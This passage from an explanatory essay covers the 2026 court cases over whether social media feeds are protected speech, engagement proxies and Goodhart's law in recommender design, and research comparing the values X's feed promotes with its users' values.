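His division of the feed into two parts is also hard to apply to some rules. Meta argued that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate. Davila found that they come at different stages, since platforms first remove what they forbid and then rank what is left. But the rule behind X's label for posts that push people to reply does both jobs. A person had to decide what kind of post deserves the label, and the label is meant to change how the engagement formula treats the post, so a judge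 would have trouble assigning the rule to either part.

Davila wrote that the companies' standards condemn posts that encourage self-harm, yet their recommenders may promote the same posts. A feed can therefore contain a rule that expresses its makers' beliefs and a ranking process that works against that rule.

Critics have objected to the ruling on behalf of both platforms and users. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, calls it a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Before the ruling, The Future of Free Speech's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) had argued that platforms make "a series of editorial decisions" when they use algorithms to promote some posts and demote others. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief by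 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that relies on the teenagers' own rights. People have a right to receive speech as well as to produce it, so that argument would hold even if feeds expressed nothing. Davila answered that minors can still search for whatever they want, though that may be little help to a teenager who doesn't know what to search for.

The decision is also provisional, as Davila wrote that further facts could show the provisions to be unconstitutional. The companies appealed, and later in August he again declined to block the law while the appeal was pending, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. In September they made the same request to the appeals court, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

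### Anderson v. TikTok and the price of calling a feed speech

Companies don't always want a feed to be their own speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. A company that relies on it wants to argue that the content came from someone else.

In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit let the case go ahead. According to *Social Media Websites' Liability for Algorithms*, the judges applied *Moody* and decided that TikTok's algorithm reflected editorial judgement. They treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, even though somebody else had made the video, and concluded that Section 230 did not protect it. The Federalist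 Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* describes the ruling as turning *Moody*'s free-speech logic back against the platforms.

A company's interest therefore depends on which kind of case it is fighting:

| | If the feed is the company's expression | If the feed only reflects its users |
|---|---|---|
| A state restricts the feed, and the company invokes the First Amendment | Helps the company | Hurts it |
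| A user sues over a recommendation, and the company invokes Section 230 | Hurts the company, on the reasoning in *Anderson* | Helps it |

Taken together, the two courts' reasoning makes TikTok's feed expressive enough to lose its Section 230 immunity but not expressive enough to gain constitutional protection. The law firm Crowell & Moring had expected, roughly, that companies would gain one protection when they lost the other, but its *The Pipe, Not the Posts* notes that Davila's order puts that trade-off in doubt. Neither court has to follow the other, and the Supreme Court has not reconciled them. The majority in *Moody* never addressed Section 230, as AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* points out, and the Court had earlier declined to decide whether the law covered Google's recommendations of Islamic State videos.

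The companies can consistently claim the selection of posts as their own speech while disowning the posts themselves. The editor of a poetry anthology expresses her taste in choosing the poems, although she wrote none of them. Kagan said much the same about feeds, where the individual messages come from users and the larger offering is the platform's. The distinction is harder to apply when a post harms someone who would never have seen it without the selection, because a court then has to decide whether to blame the post or the selection.

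### Verdicts about design

In the biggest trials of 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers largely avoided the speech question by attacking the products' design. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Instagram had recommended the accounts of potential child abusers to minors, and held Meta liable for $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective design, in a case brought by a plaintiff who said the platforms had harmed her mental health as a child. Zhao reports that the Los Angeles judge refused a new trial on 9 June. The judge rejected the companies' Section 230 defence because she considered the verdict to be based on design features rather than content. In New Mexico, a judge went on to hear the state's separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance.

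Meta also tried to use Section 230 to stop a federal case before trial. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit decided that it did not yet have jurisdiction over Meta's appeal, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the judges held Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not protect a company from being sued.

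The trial opened later that month. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of deliberately designing addictive systems despite knowing the risks, and some projections put the possible damages above $1 trillion (Hutchinson, *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, 2026). The trial ended within days, when Meta agreed on 26 August to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures, settling the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Because of the settlement, there was no verdict on the states' accusations about Meta's intentions.

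A product's design can be defective even if nobody wanted the defect and the product expresses nothing. In this respect a design case is closer to Klenk's account of embodied value than to van de Poel and Kroes's. A jury can look at what a feed makes easy or hard for ordinary users and hold the maker responsible for it, whatever the maker intended. The states went further when they accused Meta of knowing the risks and keeping the design. If they had proved that, it would have been some evidence of Meta's priorities as well as of its product's effects.

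### What a ruling on speech leaves open

Even if the Supreme Court held that a feed built purely for engagement is not speech, someone would still have chosen engagement. The ruling would mean only that this choice conveys no message of the sort the First Amendment protects. A ruling that such feeds are speech would not show that their makers believe in engagement, since the First Amendment protects a newspaper's gossip columns even if its owner despises gossip and prints it to sell papers.

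Protection also depends on factors unrelated to a feed's content. Barrett noted in *Moody* that foreign companies based abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a platform whose leaders set its content policy from another country might not be protected. If an American company bought that platform and kept its code and policies unchanged, the feed could gain protection while encoding the same goals as before.

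Even if a court rules that a feed is expressive, the state may still be able to regulate it. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* notes that First Amendment protection is not absolute, and that governments can usually argue that a restriction is justified. The legal dispute is partly about how strong California's reasons must be, which is a separate question from whether Meta's feed carries Meta's values.

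The lawsuits have been more useful as a source of evidence. The companies' lawyers are a weak source because they describe the feeds differently from case to case, but engineers also have to describe the systems to the court. YouTube's vice-president of engineering stated in the California case that its recommender is meant to predict what each user will find "relevant, enjoyable, and valuable", and that it is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". He was describing an intended value, and the court did not have to determine whether YouTube's feed actually serves it.

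## Clicks as a stand-in for satisfaction

YouTube told the Californian court that its recommender is meant to pursue "long-term user satisfaction". Engineers with that goal have to give the recommender a proxy for satisfaction, such as clicks. However sincere they are, the feed will serve the value they intended only if the proxy tracks satisfaction.

### Good predictors and bad targets

A proxy can predict satisfaction well just by rising and falling with it in the cases people usually encounter, but it is a good objective only if the options that score highest on it are also among the most satisfying. A feed shows people only the top of a ranking, so a proxy can be right about nearly every video and still fail as an objective because it is wrong about the few that people see.

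Suppose a site has 1,000 videos of three kinds:

| Kind of video | Number | Chance of a click | Value to a viewer, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 600 | 2% | 2 |
| Good | 390 | 10% | 8 |
| Clickbait | 10 | 20% | 1 |

Clicks predict value very well here, with a correlation of 0.89. But if the site has room for ten videos and picks the ones most likely to be clicked, it shows ten pieces of clickbait with an average value of 1, while ten videos picked at random would average 4.3.

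So far nobody has reacted to the ranking. Now suppose the makers of half the dull videos notice what the site promotes and repackage their work as clickbait. The correlation between clicks and value falls to −0.20, so clicks are no longer even a good predictor of value.

People call both effects *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommenders, describes the law roughly as the idea that using a metric as a goal or incentive changes its meaning. That fits the makers' reaction better than the ten pieces of clickbait, which did their damage before the meaning of clicks had changed. The remedies also differ, since the site could remove ten bad videos by hand, but once makers are reacting to the ranking it needs a measure they can't easily inflate.

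### From stars to surveys

The first recommender systems asked people for their opinions. In the mid-1990s, GroupLens had readers of Usenet, an early discussion network, rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix's early system used star ratings. According to Partnership on AI, getting people to rate everything they read or watched proved hard, so designers turned to tracking things users did anyway, such as clicking on a headline.

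The ratings people did give were also flawed. YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported in 2009 that the overwhelming majority of videos on the site had five stars, because people who found a video only all right didn't bother to rate it. Netflix's head of product, Todd Yellin, said that people's ratings were a poor match for what they watched. His example in Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) is someone who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. Netflix replaced stars with thumbs up or down in 2017, after tests in which thumbs tripled the number of ratings (Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*).

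Clicks solved the problem of scarcity, but people click before they know what they are getting. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, describes a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. She clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match. A system that counts clicks records each of these as a success. YouTube's switch to viewing time in 2012 immediately cut views by 20%, but the company kept the change.

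Viewing time is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. Goodrow gives the example of himself staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube told Fortune (2019) that it had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", partly by using surveys. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Since most people don't receive a survey or don't answer it, a model predicts how they would have responded. YouTube checks the predictions against some real answers that it keeps out of the training data.

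Star ratings had returned, but the platform now chose whom to ask instead of waiting for volunteers. People still tend to give fours and fives. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) mention a YouTube survey that dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Their paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items.

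Facebook does the same with Reels, its short videos. It asks users "How well does this video match your interests?" and trains a model on the answers, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

YouTube also wants more than satisfied viewers. Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and that YouTube doesn't want to recommend it. A better satisfaction survey wouldn't solve this problem, so YouTube relies on paid evaluators to judge such videos and on a model trained to imitate the evaluators.

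### One user with two selves

Viewing time can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They give each user two selves. The reflective self knows what she wants from a visit, and the impulsive self only wants the next item. A session works like this:

1. The user consumes an item. While her reflective self is interested, the item is worth *v* to her on average. The time it takes has a cost, *W*, which is the worth of whatever else she could be doing.
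2. After each item, her reflective interest continues with probability *q*. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing to her.
3. With probability *p*, the item also hooks her impulsive self, and she goes straight on to the next without deciding to. Otherwise her reflective self decides, and she leaves if she has had enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's *moreishness*, as with crisps. The averages for a visit are:

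items consumed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Take *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. The user wants ten items and gains 2 from each, so a visit without any impulsive viewing is worth 20 to her. If *p* is 0.8, she watches four more items than she wanted, at a cost of 1 each. The session is now 14 items long and worth 16. Raising *p* further gives this:

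| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 34 items and leave her 4 worse off. Her reflective self predicts this, so she stops visiting. The company sees use climb steadily until one of its keenest users suddenly quits.

The company could also have reached 14 items by improving its content. If *q* rises to about 0.93, she *wants* 14 items, and the visit is worth 28 to her instead of 16. Session length is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell whether the change helped her or just made it harder for her to stop.

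The things that hook people are often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose *v* rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The user is then best off when *p* is about 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. Sessions are longest, at nearly 40 items, when *p* is about 0.97, but she gains nothing from them.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally worthwhile. Maximising engagement can fail users even when nobody watches impulsively, as when a site offers a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. To find out which situation it is in, a platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay, or check whether they leave when it suggests a break.

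The model assumes that the user can accurately judge what a visit will be worth. If she underestimates how long she'll stay, she may keep coming back even though the visits leave her worse off, and the company won't get the warning that her quitting would have given. The model also assumes that her tastes are fixed, which rules out habits that grow with use. Finally, it assumes that her reflective self is always right, but someone who plans to spend the evening on philosophy and watches football instead may have been wrong about what she needed.

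### Working backwards from a complaint

Real platforms measure much more than session length. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) try to infer value from all of these measurements together. They treat whether a user values a recommendation as a hidden yes-or-no variable. To connect this variable to the data, they must assume what one behaviour means, and they call that behaviour the *anchor*. On Twitter, they chose pressing the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody does this to something they value.

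Suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value, and never on the ones they do. If they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then about a tenth of those were unwanted, so there is about a 90% chance that a user values a notification they reply to. The real model also has to account for behaviours that depend on each other, since nobody can reply to a tweet without opening it.

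Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of Twitter notifications, covering millions of users. An early version estimated a 32% chance that people valued a notification they had clicked on, lower than the 50% it assumed before seeing any behaviour. This was because people often open a notification to find out what it is and only then complain about it. Once the model accounted for this, the estimate was 65% for a click, 77% for watching a video and 93% for a reply.

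The model also learned that what one behaviour indicates can depend on another, which a plain weighted sum of behaviours can't capture. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value when the user had opened the notification from her phone's home screen (91%), but not when she was already in the app and clicked on it there (64%).

These percentages depend on rough assumptions. To estimate how opening and complaining relate to value, the researchers compared notifications that an algorithm had chosen with ones sent at random, and assumed that the random ones had no value. They also assumed that a complaint means the same thing whatever the user did before making it. Their evidence that the model works is that its results look sensible. They recommend also comparing such a model with survey answers, but didn't do so in this study.

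The figure for replies shows what can go wrong. X later found that angry replies were filling its feed with ragebait. Someone who replies angrily but never presses "See less often" makes replies look like a sign of value, so the model's "value" is closer to a low chance that people will press that button.

We can learn more about whose values a feed carries from the anchor than from a weight, because a designer who chooses an anchor has to say what she will accept as proof that a user did or didn't value something. Milli and colleagues intend their method to make designers face that question. They decided against using likes, for example, because people also like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

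### What the feed never offers

A user's behaviour can't reveal a taste for something they have never seen. The Chinese video platform that told its users to go to bed seems to have missed their interest in celebrities for this reason. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) work out how much users could lose this way.

In their model, the platform offers a user two items at each visit, and she picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to a small fraction *p* of users and −1 to the rest, so their average worth is zero. If one user in a thousand loves niche items, they are worth 999 to her. A random element, different for each item, makes choices vary from visit to visit. The user always picks the option that is best for her at that moment, and picking either item counts as engagement.

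If *p* is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing two popular items every time. It could instead start with one popular and one niche item, then go back to two popular items if the user's choices suggest that she isn't a niche lover. With the mixed pair, the chance that an ordinary user picks anything on the first visit is 76%, down from 84%. But the trial is usually short, because 91% of ordinary users pass over the niche item the first time, while a niche lover almost always takes it.

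The cost therefore depends on how much the platform cares about later visits:

| Weight on each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in users' total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient platform could raise its users' total utility by half and lose about a thousandth of its engagement, but nearly all of the gain goes to one user in a thousand. With a weight of 0.99, each of the other 999 ends up about 0.3% worse off. Whether this counts as a 53% improvement depends on whether it makes sense to add up benefits across people, and on whether anyone gets 999 times as much from a video as others do.

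Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a less extreme spread of tastes and a platform that didn't know how the tastes were distributed. The platform showed users a mix of the two kinds of content for a trial period, then gave each user more of what she had chosen. This still raised utility a lot and lost very little engagement, provided that few enough users liked the niche content.

The model has only one niche, while a real site has thousands. Trying each of them on each user would take far longer than a visit or two unless the site could guess where to start. The method also needs space for a safe choice beside the risky one, which an app that plays one video at a time doesn't have. Because the model's users never watch anything against their own interests, it leaves out the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. A real platform could try many niches with each user and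 still keep people watching things against their own interests.

### Users who train the algorithm

Users can also try to influence what the platform infers about them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks when this is worth the effort. The user again has two selves, but now the reflective one decides whether to start on an item and the impulsive one decides how long to stay. The algorithm's objective is to keep her engaged for as long as possible, and it learns what kind of user she is from what she accepts and refuses.

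One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Say calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long. If she accepts the singer, the algorithm will go on offering the singer. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time, but from then on she gets calm music. Refusing costs her 8 now and gains her 2 on every later occasion, so it pays only if she looks far enough ahead. The number of recommendations she has to take into account must be more than:

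value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting one)

In this case the threshold is 10/(10 − 8) = 5. If the singer were worth 9.5 to her, it would be 20. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm has in effect trained her. The threshold matters only when she is outnumbered by people who want the singer. If enough users are like her, the algorithm offers calm music anyway.

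A button can make this easier. Suppose she can press one to show that she isn't interested, and pressing it takes 1 unit of effort. She can then make her point while still listening to the singer on nearly half of the occasions, instead of refusing every time. Steering the algorithm becomes less of a burden, so the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5.

Such buttons exist on most platforms, but few people use them. Most of the companies at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that at most a few per cent of users did, not counting the button for following an account. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, observed that little was known about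 whether YouTube's buttons worked or whether people were aware of them.

Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Real users have to guess what a click will teach the system. If Shirali's model is roughly right, though, feeds will do more for people who plan ahead than for people who don't, who probably need the help more.

### The defence of behaviour

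Engineers have good reasons to rank by engagement. Data on behaviour is plentiful, whereas surveys annoy people, and those who answer may not be typical. One platform at the workshop said its models' predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation.

Survey answers also depend on the wording. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get quite different answers, so the company can try out questions until one gives the result it wants. Cunningham and colleagues report a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. If they are right, a ranking built on that question would look like the users' own judgement even though Facebook had picked the question for the answers it produced.

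Behaviour is also hard for an individual to fake, because watching a documentary about Ukraine takes much longer than giving it five stars. But organised groups can fake engagement, and creators can attract clicks with misleading titles. Cunningham and colleagues note that people can game both engagement and user controls, and a survey of randomly chosen users is harder to manipulate because nobody can volunteer for it.

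Ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 for comparison saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so return visits are better evidence of welfare than long sessions. That argument is weaker if people return out of habit.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) offers a less obvious argument for using behaviour as a signal. It splits the prediction of each behaviour into four parts: the item's true value to the user, a bias in how people respond to the item, random error, and whatever the item's maker has done to provoke the behaviour. If makers do nothing to provoke it, the best weight for a behaviour is proportional to how well it separates good items from bad ones, divided by the variance of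 the random error.

Suppose likes are three times as good as viewing time at separating two videos, but their predictions have nine times the variance because likes are rare. The best formula then gives viewing time three times the weight of likes. With suitable numbers, it puts the better video first 84% of the time, compared with 78% if the weights are reversed and 76% for either signal alone. A designer who trusted likes more should still give them less weight, which is one more reason not to read a weight as an opinion. The researchers tested the approach on data about 70 million links shared on Facebook. Accounting for variance gave users more value, by the study's measure, and also reduced misinformation, even though the formula did not include it.

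In this model, makers' tricks do users no harm, because two makers with the same costs use them equally and the effects cancel out. In the clickbait example, only the makers of dull videos use tricks, and the result is much worse for viewers.

Some of the conflict between engagement and satisfaction is a conflict between short-term and long-term engagement, as with Facebook's notifications. Facebook also removed some of its quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% in three weeks and had more than recovered after three months. A company could detect these delayed effects from behaviour alone if it tracked users for long enough.

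But a company that judges everything by return visits will judge its surveys that way too. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) recommends its new model partly by citing gains in engagement and retention. The formula may therefore include users' satisfaction as a proxy for the firm's goal of keeping them, which would make satisfaction an adopted goal for as long as it tracks retention.

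## What users say they value and what feeds show them

A platform that surveys its users chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Outside researchers have run their own surveys of X users and compared the answers with those users' feeds. Some studies asked about individual posts and others about people's values in general. X's feed looks noticeably worse in the studies about values.

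### Asking about one tweet at a time

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American users of Twitter (now X), recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side.

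According to an earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, 62% of the political tweets the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility to political opponents appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Readers felt more of every emotion measured, including happiness, when they read the algorithm's tweets, though anger rose most. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep people coming back.

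When asked what they wanted to see, participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site, but the overall preference for its tweets was small. The ratings support the complaint that Twitter was showing people things they didn't want, but only for political tweets.

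The comparison with followed accounts matters because people might have chosen to follow angry accounts themselves. The control is imperfect because an algorithm also influences whom people follow over time, as Gauthier and colleagues found with conservative activists. This influence would probably make the chronological feed angrier too, so the measured difference would understate the algorithm's effect.

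### Schwartz's nineteen values

In the audit, users weren't asked why they wanted to see a tweet. Another group of researchers asked whether X promotes posts that express its users' values. They took their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that apply across situations and guide people's lives. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) describes the history of his scale. Schwartz's original 1992 theory had ten values and drew on a questionnaire completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined version has nineteen values and a 57-item questionnaire, tested on 6,059 people in ten countries.

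Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motivations, and values on opposite sides, such as personal achievement and caring for others, tend to conflict. The questionnaire measures how important each value is to a person relative to the rest, so someone who cares about all nineteen will still rank some of them lowest.

The values fall into four groups. The last column gives the main result of the study of X described below, where a positive number means that X was more likely to promote posts expressing those values:

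| Group | Values | Promotion by X |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Personal security, security of society, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, novelty, pleasure | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, equality and concern for all people, protecting nature, tolerance | −0.054 |

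("Conservation" here means keeping things as they are. Protecting nature belongs to the opposite group.)

Measuring the values in a post is harder than measuring them in a person. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts from X, scoring how strongly each post expressed each of nineteen values from 0 to 6. Everyone agreed that a post reading "Not all disabilities are visible!" expressed equality and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20, where 1 means they ranked the values in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Small differences in ratings can lower this correlation a lot, because most posts express few values and a single point can rearrange the order, but people still often saw different values in the same post.

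The researchers then trained a language model on the posts that people agreed about most, and used 25 calibration questions to adjust its ratings to each person. The adjusted ratings correlated with the person's own at 0.33, so they predicted what that person would see in a post rather poorly, but better than another person's ratings did.

### What X promotes and what its users value

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used this model to study the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They matched the sample to the national population on ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant completed a values questionnaire and installed a browser extension that collected posts from the "Following" and "For You" feeds. The researchers worked out which values made a post by a followed account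 more likely to reach the "For You" feed. This comparison excluded posts from accounts the participant didn't follow, which X also recommends.

X was most likely to promote posts about obeying rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and most likely to hold back posts about caring for others and being dependable.

To see whose values these were, the researchers compared each participant's ranking of the nineteen values with several other rankings. The accounts people followed matched the participants' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The values X promoted from those same accounts had an average correlation of −0.15 with the participant's own. Roughly, this means that if two values are picked at random, the user ranks the one X promotes more above the other about 45% of the time, slightly less often than chance.

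The results differed by party:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X promoted, in a repeat of the study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values users *thought* X promoted | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Posts the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

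X's promotion ran against Democrats' values in both studies and was close to neutral for Republicans. That is a safer summary than the ratio three of the researchers give in an article for The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff, where they write that the promoted content is more than four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans. The ratio is a poor measure because the Republican figure is so close to zero that it changed sign in the repeat study.

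"Misaligned" also has a milder meaning here than usual. The ratings record how strongly a post expresses a value, so a negative correlation means only that X tends to promote values the user ranks lower. If a woman ranks caring first and tradition fifteenth, and X shows her a lot of posts about family Christmases, her feed counts as misaligned. She may find these posts dull or enjoy them, but they don't attack anything she believes in. Some of what X promoted was surely ragebait, as X's own staff later acknowledged, but these correlations don't measure how much.

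Another problem is that the model predicts what each person would see in a post. Epstein and colleagues had found that, for eight of the nineteen values, people who hold a value are more likely to see it in other people's posts. Some of the match between users and the accounts they follow could therefore come from users reading their own values into those accounts. That can't easily explain the negative result, though, because the same model rated both the posts X promoted and the ones it didn't promote.

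### How much the replies explain

People liked and reposted things that matched their values, but X didn't learn from that. Epstein and colleagues suggest that it learned too much from replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, but X gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. The researchers cite a ratio of up to 27 to 1 from Twitter's 2023 documentation, which is half the ratio that NYU's researchers gave for that year. X had published nothing newer by the time of the study.

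Even the lower ratio makes replies very influential. Suppose 6.8% of a user's actions are replies and, for simplicity, the rest are likes. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, replies make up about two-thirds of her weighted engagement. At the ratio of 10 to 1 that X published in August 2026, they would still make up about 42%.

Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats on X see posts that conflict with their values, reply to argue, and so train the system to show them more such posts. This is plausible and fits X's later admission that its reply predictor had been spreading ragebait. But the study offers little evidence for it. The researchers could label the values in only 961 actions by 149 people, so the results for replies seem to rest on about 65 replies.

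The size of the effect is also hard to explain by replies alone. Democrats' replies correlated with their values at −0.07, while X's promotion correlated with them at −0.23. If X had used only each Democrat's own replies, the second figure would probably have been closer to the first. Replies explain even less for Republicans, who mostly replied to posts that matched their values.

Other users' behavior on X may explain some of the difference. Epstein and colleagues also found that a post's total likes, reposts and replies from all users matched participants' values less well than participants' own likes and reposts did. These totals also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A model that learns partly from popularity would lean the same way for every user.

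This could produce the party gap without a feedback loop. The paper gives a single promotion figure for each value and appears to compare every participant with the same nineteen figures. If so, X might promote tradition and rule-following equally to everyone, and Republicans would get a better match simply because they rank those values higher. For the proposed loop to occur, X would have to treat Democrats differently because of how they behave.

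Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational, and that the gap might come from the amount of right-wing content on X or from how differently the two parties' supporters react to what they see. The paper leaves a causal test to future work. One such test would change the reply weight for a random group of users and measure which values their feeds promote afterwards. X could do this in a week, and may already have the data from testing its boost for friends' replies in 2026.

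Some coverage of the study overstated its results. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that people respond more readily to posts they object to than to those they agree with. The table above shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up more than 90% of the recorded actions.

On this evidence, X's feed did not reflect the values of its Democratic users very well, but that doesn't mean it reflected the values of X's staff. Someone at X decided that replies should count heavily, so the staff demonstrably adopted the goal of getting replies. The behaviour of users, most of them strangers to any given participant, may have turned that decision into a preference for tradition over caring. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone designed the feed to favour tradition.

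### Letting users set the weights

If the trouble is that X learns from the wrong behaviour, one remedy is to ask people directly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, several of whom also worked on the study of X, built a ranking that does this. The language model GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on Schwartz's nineteen values, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The formula has the same shape as X's:

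score = Σ (user's weight for a value × strength of that value in the post)

In one example post, a man explains how he got promoted to vice-president at Amazon. GPT-4o rated the post 6 for achievement, 3 for power and 0 for caring. The post scores 3 for a user who weights achievement at 1 and power at −1, and −3 for one who weights caring at 1 and achievement at −0.5. The second user probably never sees it.

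In the first experiment, 141 people filled in the values questionnaire. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's own "For You" feed and ranked them by one value that the person held strongly. Participants saw the top twenty posts from this ranking beside X's own top twenty, without labels, and said which feed contained more of the named value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised feeds ranked for caring in 90% of cases, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked for not upsetting others.

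In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could adjust one value, several, or all nineteen. Those who adjusted only one picked out their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who adjusted more than one. The lower rate is still better than chance, but it suggests that a panel of nineteen sliders gives users less control than it appears to.

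For the 47 people who could use all the sliders, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the new order of posts with X's. The average correlation (Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of posts) was 0.06, so X's ranking and the user's agreed on about 53% of pairs. The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

A correlation near zero can't show that much, since shuffling the posts would have given about the same result. X had also already selected all the posts, so the correlation doesn't measure how well X chose them from the much larger number available. And the new formula doesn't account for what a post is about or who wrote it. A cycling fan might be delighted with a feed that put her favourite cyclists at the top, even though it would be just as far from her value ranking.

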